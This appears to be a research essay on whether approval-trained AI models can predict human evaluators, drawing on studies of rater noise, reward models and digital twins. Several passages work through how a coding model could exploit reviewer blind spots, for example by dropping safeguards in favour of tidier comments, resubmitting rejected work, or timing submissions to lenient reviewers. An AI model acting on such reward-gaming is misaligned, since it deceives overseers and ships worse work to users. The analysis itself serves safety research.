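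Probabilistic simulation is still possible, and a model trained for approval only needs to predict the expected score. Suppose the coding model can write a patch that protects against lost edits, which the reviewer would score 7.0 on average, or one with tidier comments but no protection, which would average 7.4. Suppose also that her scores for the same patch vary with a standard deviation of one point. If she scored both patches independently, the one without protection would score higher only about 61% of the time. Over a thousand tasks, though, leaving out the protection would gain about 400 points, and the model would not have to predict which tasks would go well. Cursor's Tab similarly has to decide whether to show a suggestion without knowing whether the user will accept it.

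When the reward is approval instead of a score, the expected reward is the chance of approval, which noise in the scores can raise. Suppose a patch's scores average 6 and approval requires a 7. If the noise is normally distributed, the patch has a 16% chance of approval when the standard deviation is one point and a 31% chance when it is two. A model that could resubmit refused work would benefit more from the noise. A bad patch with a 30% chance of approval in each review would have a 66% chance of passing at least one of three independent reviews.

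This reply to the objection from noise is convincing about the goal, since the model doesn't need to predict the noise. But it still has to learn the expected scores, and it has only noisy scores to learn from.

### How noise slows learning

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two versions of a model gets more approval. The verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.5, about what approve-or-refuse verdicts have when the reviewer approves half the patches, and the versions differ by 0.1 in mean approval. The usual formula for the number of ratings needed per version is

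n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / 0.1² ≈ 390.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of ratings needed, to about 1,570 per version.

A rare blind spot may not come up often enough to detect. If only ten scored patches have the flaw and ten comparable ones don't, the difference in approval would have to be about 0.63 for the same test to detect it reliably. A busy reviewer won't provide hundreds of ratings on one point of style. Grimstad and Jørgensen point out that inconsistent verdicts also make it harder for people to learn from each other's judgements.

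The counter-reply has two weaknesses. First, each reward adjusts the model a little, so a small advantage in one direction can accumulate over thousands of tasks even if no single comparison is statistically significant. Second, a capable model may start with a good guess about what reviewers overlook, and would then need fewer verdicts to confirm it.

Occasion noise accounts for only part of the 390 ratings required. If the two versions work on different patches, much of the variation comes from the patches themselves. If noise makes up a fifth of the variance, a perfectly consistent reviewer would reduce the number needed only to about 310.

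Developers also have reasons to remove noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model only on clear preferences, because people were so inconsistent about slight ones. Sibony recommends averaging several independent judgements. Both methods make the signal cleaner, which also makes an evaluator's regular mistakes easier for the model to learn. More consistent verdicts improve safety only if they are right about the flaws that matter.

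### Chance or unobserved causes

So far, noise has meant whatever the model can't predict. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman describes it as a statistical phenomenon that nobody can identify in any single judgement. That leaves open whether the reviewer's verdict is random or has causes that the model has no information about.

Some variation in an evaluator's verdicts has causes. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator from the community shown in a set of AI-generated images rated some of them again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate, at 0.54 on a version of kappa that penalises large changes more than small ones. The researchers inspected the changed ratings and concluded that the annotator had probably become more critical of how the images represented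 people. A model given only the images would treat this change as noise, but it could learn the trend if it were also given the dates of the ratings.

Other suggested causes are less well established. Kahneman mentions evidence that judges' sentences vary with the outside temperature, and *Noise* also discusses mood and hunger. Prospect's *Signal failure*, a critical review of the book, says that other experts have challenged some of the studies the book cites, including one about judges. Knowing the weather in the reviewer's city might therefore not help a model predict the reviewer's verdict.

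On a borderline case, the cause of a changed verdict may be too small to find. Ulery and colleagues describe statistical models in which each item has a hidden value and each examiner has a personal threshold. A slight shift in the reviewer's attention makes no difference when a patch is far above her threshold, but changes her verdict when the patch is just at it. This would explain why the examiners' changes of mind clustered on certain pairs of prints.

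The noise ceiling therefore depends on what the predictor can observe. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) illustrates this with planets and share prices. Known features predict the motions of planets well but leave much of the movement in share prices unexplained. Discovering a new feature that predicted share prices would lower the best achievable error, which would make every older theory less complete even though its predictions were the same as before.

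Suppose the reviewer approves every patch of a certain kind in the morning but only 40% of them in the afternoon, for 70% overall. A model that doesn't know the time can be right at most 70% of the time. A model that knows the time can be right 80% of the time by predicting approval in the morning and refusal in the afternoon. If it can also choose when to submit, it can get every such patch approved. A model that can neither observe nor influence the cause of the variation has to treat it as chance, whether the cause is a bad night's sleep or a die the reviewer rolls to decide which patches to test.

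## Stable differences between evaluators

An idiosyncrasy is a stable difference between one evaluator's verdicts and other people's. For example, a code reviewer's dislike of long functions affects her verdict every time she sees one, while a bad night's sleep may affect it only once. Critics of the simulation argument can also object that even if a model trained on thousands of code reviews can predict what reviewers tend to like, it cannot work out what a particular reviewer likes just by being more capable.

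### The limit on a population model

A population model is a predictor that knows how people in general judge but knows nothing about the person at hand. The best it can do is predict the shared part of each score. With the invented shares used earlier, the shared part has a variance of 0.5 and the reviewer's score has a variance of 1, so the two correlate at

0.5 / (√0.5 × √1) = √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

A person model, which also uses information about the particular evaluator, such as her scores, can reach the noise ceiling of 0.89. A population model lacks that information, so it can't exceed 0.71, even with superhuman programming ability.

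The calculation assumes that the personal part varies from patch to patch, as it does if she dislikes long functions. If she instead gives every patch one point less than her colleagues, a population model will overestimate all her scores but still rank her patches correctly, and the correlation won't fall. Her strictness then matters only because approval depends on a fixed score, 7 out of 10 in her case.

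Developers can miss this limit if they test a model against average scores. Suppose ten reviewers score each patch and the developer compares the model's predictions with the mean score. Averaging reduces the combined variance of the personal parts and the noise from 0.5 to 0.05, so the same population model correlates with the mean at √(0.5 / 0.55), or about 0.95. Its correlation with each reviewer's scores is still only 0.71.

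### How much evaluators of AI disagree

The size of the personal part depends on the task. HelpSteer2 is a public dataset in which three to five people judged each of 12,000 pairs of chatbot answers. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), in 24% of the pairs people favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference.

Experts also disagree with each other. In *EuroExec*, two business specialists separately assessed six leading models' answers to each of 413 management questions. Arnal and colleagues compared the two experts' rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.34 when the experts ranked the answers directly and 0.43 when the rankings came from a checklist. A τ of 0.34 means they ordered about two pairs in three the same way. For normally distributed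 scores, that corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.5, the same as between reviewers in the invented example.

At the other extreme, the scores that nine people gave to model answers in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. With evaluators like these, a population model could reach a correlation of √0.967, or about 0.98, with each person's scores, and individual differences would hardly matter.

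Disagreement between evaluators probably matters most when a chatbot tailors its answers to a user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models' scores correlated at only about 0.3 with people's ratings of such answers, and strong AI judges did about as well. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so some of the shortfall may be impossible for any population model to eliminate. But the reward models were small, and larger ones might do better.

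### Telling taste from noise

None of these figures shows how much of the disagreement is taste and how much is noise. Arnal and colleagues found that a single expert's ranking, scores and checklist agreed with each other (τ between 0.67 and 0.77) much better than two experts agreed. But the expert assessed the answers only once, using all three methods, so a passing impression could have affected all three results.

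Few datasets record the same person judging the same item more than once, so researchers can instead check whether a person differs from the others in the same way across items. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, did this with four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each verdict. They shuffled the annotators' names among the four responses to each item, and repeated this 5,000 times. The annotators' habits differed substantially more under the real names than under the shuffled ones, which would not be expected if the annotators were interchangeable.

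Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the annotator. It was right 57% of the time from one response and 96% of the time from the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the habits concern how people write, such as the length of their explanations, so recognising an annotator may be easier than predicting her verdicts.

The same person can also score similar answers very differently. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored answers from 0 to 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases where one person scored two very similar exchanges. The typical participant's scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these cases. The exchanges weren't identical, so some of the differences may have been justified, but a developer who treated every difference between two PRISM participants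 as a difference in taste would be modelling a lot of noise.

### What a pooled reward model learns

Most reward models are population models because developers pool many people's verdicts and leave out who gave them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects verdicts but isn't among the reward model's inputs. Examples include the evaluator's identity, the date and the instructions she was following.

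They imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise school students on university admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the poorer students.

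Suppose 80% of users value essay tips 1 point more than the grant information, while the other 20% value the grant information 10 points more. On average, users value the grant information 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points more. But each comparison records only which content a user preferred, not by how much. The essay tips win 80% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted with Christiano and colleagues' formula will score them ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4 points, higher.

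Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. With unlimited data, and if every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory:

Borda count of a = average over all answers b of P(a person from the pool prefers a to b).

They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Because the Borda count is a voting rule, an evaluator may be able to shift the result in her favor by misreporting her preferences.

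The mix of reviewers therefore determines which blind spots a reward model inherits. If eight reviewers in ten overlook lost edits, a tidy patch that loses them will usually beat a plainer patch that doesn't, and the reward model will learn to prefer it. If only one in ten does, the others outvote her, and a model trained on the pooled verdicts isn't rewarded for exploiting her mistake.

When evaluators have opposite preferences, a reward model may also learn to rely on irrelevant features. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up spurious cues such as text format.

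Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their ideas on an Anthropic dataset in which some people chose the more helpful of two answers and others chose the more harmless. Using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, they measured how often a reward model scored the harmful answer higher. The model did so for 52.4% of prompts when trained only on the helpfulness choices, 3.7% when trained only on the harmlessness choices, and 25.1% when trained on both without labels showing which was which.

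Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of values for each answer. From this they calculate r², the share of the variation in value that the answers account for. In one version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture. The method can detect that something hidden affects the verdicts, but it can't separate taste from noise, since both count towards the remaining 0.47.

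*Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes AI judges trained to predict a distribution of verdicts, which amounts to simulating a crowd probabilistically. If 70% of reviewers would approve a patch, the correct prediction for a randomly chosen reviewer is a 70% chance of approval. That prediction is badly wrong for a reviewer who always refuses patches of that kind.

Better reasoning may not help a model predict disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning helped models trained on human feedback, but that models trained on automatically checked answers may overlook important disagreements. Training on problems with checkable answers gives a model little practice in predicting where people will differ.

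### Predicting one evaluator from a few examples

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can predict a particular evaluator, using 4,200 verdicts from 32 trained annotators. The annotators read pairs of chatbot answers from the same Anthropic dataset and said which was more helpful or, in a separate task, more harmless. They could also give a neutral verdict. Each task had 21 annotators, who judged 100 pairs each, and ten people did both.

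The annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained their verdicts aloud. This took about five minutes per pair, compared with one minute for the verdict. For each annotator, He and colleagues set aside 40 pairs as possible examples and tested predictions on the other 60. They gave a model one, two, four or eight of the examples and asked it first whether the annotator would prefer one of the answers and, if so, which one. Some examples contained only her verdict, while others added her explanation, a log of her mouse movements and clicks, or both. They tested four models, for a total of 64 settings.

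| Prediction method | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Model without personal examples | 0.452 | 0.496 |
| Model with personal examples, average | 0.480 | 0.510 |
| Model with personal examples, best setting | 0.581 | 0.558 |

The best setting was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the annotator's explanations. Without examples, the same model scored 0.482 and 0.500. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better on helpfulness, at 0.568, but not on harmlessness. Explanations helped on both tasks, while the log of movements and clicks mostly lowered scores. Because He and colleagues picked the best setting from 64, part of its lead is probably due to luck.

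Examples from any annotator might help a model by showing it what the task looks like. To account for this, He and colleagues also scored their predictions for other annotators of the same pairs against each annotator's verdicts. Where this comparison was possible, accuracy on harmlessness was 0.477 with the annotator's own examples and 0.450 with other people's. On helpfulness, it was 0.515 and 0.471. Both differences were statistically significant. These gains of about 3 to 4 percentage points are the study's best evidence that the models learned something about individuals.

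A harder test uses only pairs on which the annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged them. These made up 20.2% of the harmlessness cases and 23.3% of the helpfulness cases. Predicting the majority verdict would always be wrong on these pairs. The models were right 36.7% of the time on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. He et al. consider this accuracy unattainable from information about the group, but random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. When the models also disagreed with the majority, they chose the annotator's verdict over the remaining one 62% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without the same figures for models that had no personal examples, it isn't clear how much the examples contributed.

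On average, the models did not significantly beat a rule that always guesses the annotator's most frequent verdict. They were 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness. The study's design may partly explain this. Annotators gave a neutral verdict 44% of the time on harmlessness and 31% on helpfulness, while models without examples almost never did. The examples couldn't teach a model how often a particular person was neutral, because He and colleagues balanced them between neutral and other verdicts wherever they could. That rate was stable across tasks, with a correlation of 0.73 among the ten people who did both.

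The models also seem to have been poor at predicting how people in general would judge a pair. The disagreement figures imply that two annotators gave the same verdict on roughly 60% of the harmlessness pairs that had a majority and 53% of the helpfulness pairs. A single colleague's verdict would therefore have predicted the annotator's about as well as the models did in their best setting. Much of the models' error probably came from mispredicting people in general.

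These results may understate what current models can do, because all four models were more than a year old when the study appeared in July 2026, and eight examples is very few. He and colleagues never asked anyone to judge the same pair twice, so the noise ceiling is unknown. If these annotators were as consistent as the returning annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a perfect person model could be right at least 68% of the time, and the best setting would fall about 10 points short of that on harmlessness.

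### Learning from one person's ratings

An evaluator's idiosyncrasies may still be learnable with enough data, as they were for chess players with thousands of recorded games. For *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected an unusually large amount of data from two doctoral students, who each rated 2,000 AI-written research ideas. They trained a separate reward model on each student's ratings and tested it on ideas for new research requests. The model trained on a student's own ratings ordered more pairs correctly than the model trained on the other student's ratings, by 76.6% to 74.7% for the first student and 80.0% to 74.6% for the second.

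Reward models trained on AI evaluators' ratings ordered between 46% and 67% of the students' pairs correctly. Comparing them with the models trained on the students' ratings isn't quite fair, because only the former had learned to use a literature review. Still, training on either student's ratings seems to have accounted for most of the accuracy, and training on those of the student being predicted added only two to five percentage points.

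Gu and colleagues then trained a small language model to write ideas that each student's reward model would score highly. The first student preferred these ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the second in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would produce results at least that high about 10% and 29% of the time, respectively. Neither student compared ideas tailored to them with ideas tailored to the other, so even a real advantage might have come from something they both like.

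A learned copy of someone's taste can also fail when a model trains against it. Gu and colleagues trained a language model against a learned copy of the taste of an AI evaluator, GPT-5.6 Terra, with and without a separate check on the quality of the ideas. Terra preferred the ideas from the version trained with the check in 69 of 76 comparisons. The version trained without it had presumably found ideas that scored well with the copy but that Terra disliked.

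A developer with fewer ratings can start from a population model and adjust it to the person. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, took a reward model trained on PRISM and estimated two numbers for each of 1,394 participants: how high or low the person tends to score, and how strongly her scores rise with the reward model's. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so Raj moved each one towards the average for all participants. The weight on the person's own estimate is

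w = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance of the estimate).

Suppose a reviewer's scores average one point below the model's predictions. If strictness has a variance of 0.25 between reviewers and each score varies around the prediction with a variance of 1, then after four scores the error variance of her average is 1/4. The weight w on that average is then 0.5, so the best guess is that she is half a point stricter than the average reviewer. After 36 scores, w is 0.9.

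This adjustment reduced the typical error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale. It had no effect on predictions of which of two answers a person would prefer, which were right 68.3% of the time. Raj shows that this was inevitable, because multiplying scores by a positive number and adding a constant never changes their order. The method can therefore account for the reviewer's strictness, but not her dislike of long functions.

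*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that can learn taste. It uses many people's comparisons to learn a small set of reward functions, then represents each person as a weighted mixture of them:

person's reward = w₁ × R₁ + w₂ × R₂ + … + w_K × R_K.

One function might reward short code, for example, and another might reward thorough tests. Once the functions are fixed, the developer needs only K weights for a new person, and a handful of comparisons can be enough to estimate them. The method works if the new person's tastes are a blend of tastes already in the data, so it would miss a blind spot that nobody else had.

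### Verdicts without names

All of these methods require a record of who gave each verdict, which developers leave out when they pool verdicts. Additional anonymous verdicts would improve a coding model's estimate of what reviewers want on average, but they wouldn't reveal one reviewer's idiosyncrasies, such as a dislike of long functions.

Even named evaluators often give too few verdicts. The median participant in PRISM completed six conversations. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset intended partly for research on personalisation. Its median is 26 conversations per participant. That is more than the eight examples He and colleagues gave their models, but far fewer than the 2,000 ratings each student provided in the study by Gu and colleagues.

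A model might recognise an evaluator without her name, from her project or the style of her requests, and chatbots that store information about their users have even more clues. But the clues have to be present when the model writes its answer, and verdicts have to vary with them often enough for the model to learn the connection during training.

General facts about an evaluator would probably help very little in predicting how strictly that person marks, though researchers who simulate survey respondents often start from such facts. Raj compared the two numbers estimated for each PRISM participant with the person's age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, the only remaining link was with gender, which accounted for 1.8% of the variation in how high or low people tended to score.

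## From predicting a population to predicting one person

A model that can't tell one reviewer from another can still forecast very accurately how a group of reviewers will judge on average. With the invented shares, its predictions can have a correlation of at most 0.71 with one reviewer's scores but up to 0.95 with the average of ten, because personal differences and noise partly cancel. With the average of a hundred reviewers, the correlation could reach 0.995, but the predictions would still leave half the variation in each person's scores unexplained.

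### Forecasting experiments

The results of social-science experiments are mostly differences between averages, which makes them easier to predict. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, treat the groups differently and compare their average answers. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and two colleagues argued that large language models can predict such results. Wang and colleagues reviewed this and similar work and concluded that models recover some findings and the direction of some effects. Models do worse on interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, and they can distort the size of effects.

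Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, repeated five published experiments with 1,052 American adults and had a language model simulate each participant. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Among the real participants, d ranged from 0.04 to 0.90. In a revised version of the study that uses Claude Opus 5.5, when the model had extensive information about each person, the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.92 but were too large by a median factor of 4.9.

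Most of that information was unnecessary for ranking the effects. Simulations based on one paragraph each participant wrote about themselves had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.94, though they exaggerated the effects slightly more. Five experiments are too few to say much about how well this generalises.

The exaggeration could come from simulated answers that vary too little, which shrinks the standard deviation and inflates d, or from overstating how strongly people respond to a change. When the model was given only people's demographics, its answers to survey questions had 70% of the real spread. The same spread in the experiments would inflate d by a factor of 1/0.70, or about 1.4, but those simulations overestimated effects by a median factor of 8.2, so most of the exaggeration must have come from overstating people's responses.

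This kind of error may not matter much for a model seeking approval. A model that correctly predicts that tidy comments raise reviewers' scores more than protection against lost edits does will choose the comments, even if it overestimates both effects.

### How to read "86% of test-retest consistency"

Park and colleagues are better known for predicting individuals. Each participant spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. They then answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes), completed a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave a language model the interview transcript, the person's survey answers (without the ones it had to predict) or both, and asked it to answer as that person would.

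In the original version, GPT-4o matched 65.67% of people's survey answers when it had the interview. The participants themselves repeated 79.53% of their answers after two weeks. The headline measure is the ratio of the two:

65.67 / 79.53 ≈ 0.83.

With both the interview and the survey, the ratio was 86%. With only age, gender, race and political ideology, it was 74%.

A predictor can score well on this measure without any information about the individual, so 86% is not the share of a person that the model has captured. The questions had 3.3 possible answers on average, so random guessing matches about 30% of people's answers, or 38% of their consistency. Always giving the most common answer matches 59.3%, or 75% of their consistency, which is as good as GPT-4o did with demographics.

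The completeness formula from earlier gives a more informative figure. Take the most common answer as the baseline and people's own consistency as the ceiling. A ratio of 86% corresponds to matching about 68.4% of answers, so

(68.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.45.

Predicting people from their own earlier answers is more accurate than treating everyone alike, and the model achieved a little under half of that improvement. Its share of the possible improvement may be even lower, because the accuracy of people's earlier answers isn't the true limit.

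The revised version did better. With the interview and survey, Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8% of answers, which is 92% of people's consistency and covers about two-thirds of that distance. The prompts also changed, so the newer model may not account for all of the improvement.

They then checked whether each simulation resembled its own person or a generic respondent. In a subsample of 200 people, simulations based on demographics agreed 75% of the time with a generic simulation, which was given no information about the person, and only 61% of the time with the actual person. With the interview and survey, agreement fell to 64% with the generic simulation and rose to 73% with the person. This is the study's best evidence that personal data made the simulations less generic and more like the individual.

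Some of this success came from finding answers in the interviews. The researchers had removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about 10% of the questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another 40%. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Outsiders can't easily check the results because the interviews are private. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before that.

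### Digital twins and new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset built for the same purpose. Over four sessions totalling almost two and a half hours, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions on topics including their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The researchers withheld 88 questions, taken from classic experiments and a pricing study, and asked them again in the last session. People's second answers predicted their first with 81.7% accuracy. The digital twins mentioned earlier, which were 71.7% accurate, come from this dataset.

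Accuracy here gives credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − actual answer| / range of the scale.

On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, a model that always predicted the midpoint would be off by a quarter of the range on average and score 0.75.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people. The participants and their twins answered the same questions, such as how likely they were to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Each twin was given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers compared these twins with twins given only 14 demographic facts and with a version of the model given no information about the person.

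A harder task is to infer what someone is like from things they wrote for other reasons. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. They also ran the models without the posts.

The table compares predictions made with a lot of personal data, with little or none, and with a simple rule. Lower is better for errors, and higher is better for everything else.

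| Prediction and measure | Extensive personal data | Little or none | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: survey answers matched | 72.8% | 60.4% (demographics) | 59.3% (most common answer) |
| Park and colleagues: personality, average error on a 1–5 scale | 0.47 | 0.65 (demographics) | 0.65 (sample average) |
| Park and colleagues: economic games, average error on a 0–1 scale | 0.29 | 0.27 (demographics) | 0.28 (sample average) |
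| Peng and colleagues: new studies, accuracy | 0.748 | 0.746 (demographics) | 0.629 (random answers) |
| Peng and colleagues: new studies, correlation across people | 0.197 | 0.145 (demographics) | 0.001 (random answers) |
| Di Cursi and colleagues: openness, GPT-4's average error on a 1–5 scale | 0.50 | 0.58 (no posts) | 0.68 (random draw from a population) |

In the study by Peng and colleagues, adding hundreds of a person's answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. The correlation across people, which is more sensitive to individual differences, did rise with more data, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The twins were more useful as a group. Their average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which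 Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people.

On the economic games, the extra data didn't help. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' own responses. Its average error on the games was 0.24, lower than any in the table, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Doing so can produce a lower error than predicting the sample average, because the median is the single prediction that minimizes average absolute error. A developer who looked only at the error would therefore choose a model that barely distinguishes between people.

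The improvement from 0.68 to 0.50 on openness is also less impressive than it looks, because a random draw from a population is a weak baseline. For normally distributed scores, its average error is about 41% larger than that of guessing the population mean. Gemma, one of the small models in the same test, had an error of 0.49 with people's posts and 0.47 without them.

Personal data helped much more with Park's survey questions than with Peng's new studies. The newer model may be part of the reason, but the relevance of the data probably matters too. Attitudes expressed in an interview or survey are a good guide to a person's other attitudes but a poor guide to how they will react to an unfamiliar hiring algorithm. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, varied the information they gave to twins answering a personality questionnaire. Answers closely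 related to the traits being measured worked nearly as well as everything known about the person, while demographics did much worse. By the same reasoning, twenty of a reviewer's past verdicts on code that saves records might help a model more than her life story would.

### Correlation across questions and across people

Researchers can correlate a model's predictions with people's answers across items for each person or across people for each item, and the two results can differ enormously. Suppose one reviewer scores three patches 3, 5 and 7, and a stricter colleague scores them 2, 4 and 6. A model predicts 2, 5 and 8 for both. Across the three patches, its predictions correlate perfectly with each reviewer's scores. But because they are the same for both reviewers, they don't show which one is stricter.

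Park and colleagues correlate across questions for each participant, as Peng and colleagues point out, which helps explain why their correlations are so much higher. For the five personality traits, simulations from demographics reached a correlation of 0.73, but their average error was no lower than that from giving everyone the sample's average scores. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so the average profile resembles nearly everyone's.

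Zhang and Ma measured both correlations for digital twins of the *Twin-2K-500* participants, using six models. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Across people, correlations on individual questions were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Across the questions that one person answered, the correlations were medium to large.

Which correlation matters depends on the model's task. A coding model choosing what kind of patch to write for one reviewer mostly needs to predict how her scores differ from patch to patch. The 0.71 in the invented example is a correlation across patches, and a model can reach it without any information specific to her. Correlation across people becomes important when she differs from her colleagues, because only then would the model do better by treating her differently.

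Wang and colleagues show that twins can reproduce an average effect across a population while predicting almost nothing about how individuals differ. They examined 12 experiments in the *Twin-2K-500* data, each with two conditions. In each experiment, they subtracted each condition's average answer, then checked whether the twins predicted which people had answered above or below it. One experiment tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their twins, a reasonably good match, but the correlation between individual people's answers and those of their own twins was 0.003.

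Randomly reassigning the twins in that experiment to people in the same condition would leave the average effect unchanged and barely reduce the accuracy of individual predictions. Across the 12 experiments, the median correlation between twins and their human counterparts was 0.028. The highest, 0.260, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

These correlations limit how many human participants simulated ones can replace. If r is the correlation within conditions, even unlimited simulated answers can replace only about r² of the human participants without losing precision. At r = 0.260, that is 6.7%, so a study that had recruited 90% of the people it needed could not make up the rest with these twins.

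Those twins came from GPT-4.1-mini, and many of the experiments had little to do with anything in people's profiles. Wang and colleagues therefore tried an easier case, where knowing someone's party should help a lot. American Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. The best model, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation with individuals of 0.222, compared with 0.190 for GPT-4.1-mini. The newer of two Qwen models predicted the group differences more accurately than the older one, but its correlation with individuals was slightly lower (0.187 versus 0.195). In these comparisons, newer models improved more consistently on groups than on individuals.

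### Why unusual people are hardest to predict

The twins in Zhang and Ma's study tended to guess too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones. Zhang and Ma treat this pull towards the average as a loss of human variety. But some of it is unavoidable, because a predictor that lacks information about a person does best by guessing near the average.

The invented shares show how much to expect. A population model predicts only the shared part of a score, so its error (the prediction minus the actual score) is the personal part and the noise with the sign reversed. If one plots the error against the actual score, the slope of the best-fitting line is

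−(0.3 + 0.2) / 1 = −0.5.

For patches that a reviewer scores two points below average, the population model's predictions will therefore be one point too high on average. A perfect model of that reviewer would have a slope of −0.2 and predict 0.4 points too high on average for the same patches, because it can't predict the noise in her scores. A negative slope indicates a problem only if it is steeper than the limited information makes unavoidable.

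GPT-4's errors in predicting openness were more lopsided. They averaged 0.50, but were about 1.1 for the quarter of people with the lowest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest quarter. For the least open people, GPT-4 did worse than a random draw from the population. Caution alone would have produced large errors at both ends. The Facebook users were an unusually open group, with a median score of 4.25 out of 5, so a model inclined to give high answers would do well with most of them and badly with the rest.

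GPT-4 and the three small models are old, so current models may well do better. The posts came to only about 870 words per person, though longer samples didn't reliably reduce the errors. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a person's actual trait scores instead of their posts, it often turned them into consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so its main difficulty seems to have been inferring a person's traits from their posts.

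Twins also have trouble reproducing mistakes that most people make. In one classic experiment, first seeing a high or low number influences people's guesses about how many African countries there are. The twins that Zhang and Ma built with Qwen 2.5 Max answered 54, the correct number, 99.95% of the time. In a task that involved guessing repeated outcomes, only 30% of people used the strategy that wins most often, but every model did. This resembles the "hyper-accuracy" that Aher and colleagues found in simulated participants, although the models here had hundreds of each person's answers to work with.

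In the economic games that Park and colleagues used, the simulated players' choices were closer to the ones that maximise earnings than people's were, and giving the model people's interviews and surveys did not change this bias. This is a difficulty for the argument from superior capability. A blind spot is a systematic mistake, and a twin that answers as a more rational person would is unlikely to reproduce it, even if everyone shares it.

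The limit doesn't seem to be fixed, though. Zhang and Ma counted how many of 16 known effects each model's twins reproduced. Five of the models had twins that reproduced between five and seven, while DeepSeek V4-Flash's reproduced 11. The models were also answering in character, and the results might differ if researchers asked them directly what share of people would make each mistake.

### Training on human choices

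If chatbots are too rational because of how developers train them, training on human behaviour should help, as it did for Maia in chess. The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, a model of human decisions that Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The fine-tuning improved its predictions of people it had not trained on, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

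This is good evidence that training on choices teaches a model how people decide. It is weaker evidence about individuals, since a model could predict new people better by knowing more about how people in general behave. To show that Centaur captures individuals, one would have to predict a person's choices twice, once giving the model that person's earlier choices and once giving it someone else's, and check that the person's own choices lead to better predictions. He and colleagues did this with annotators.

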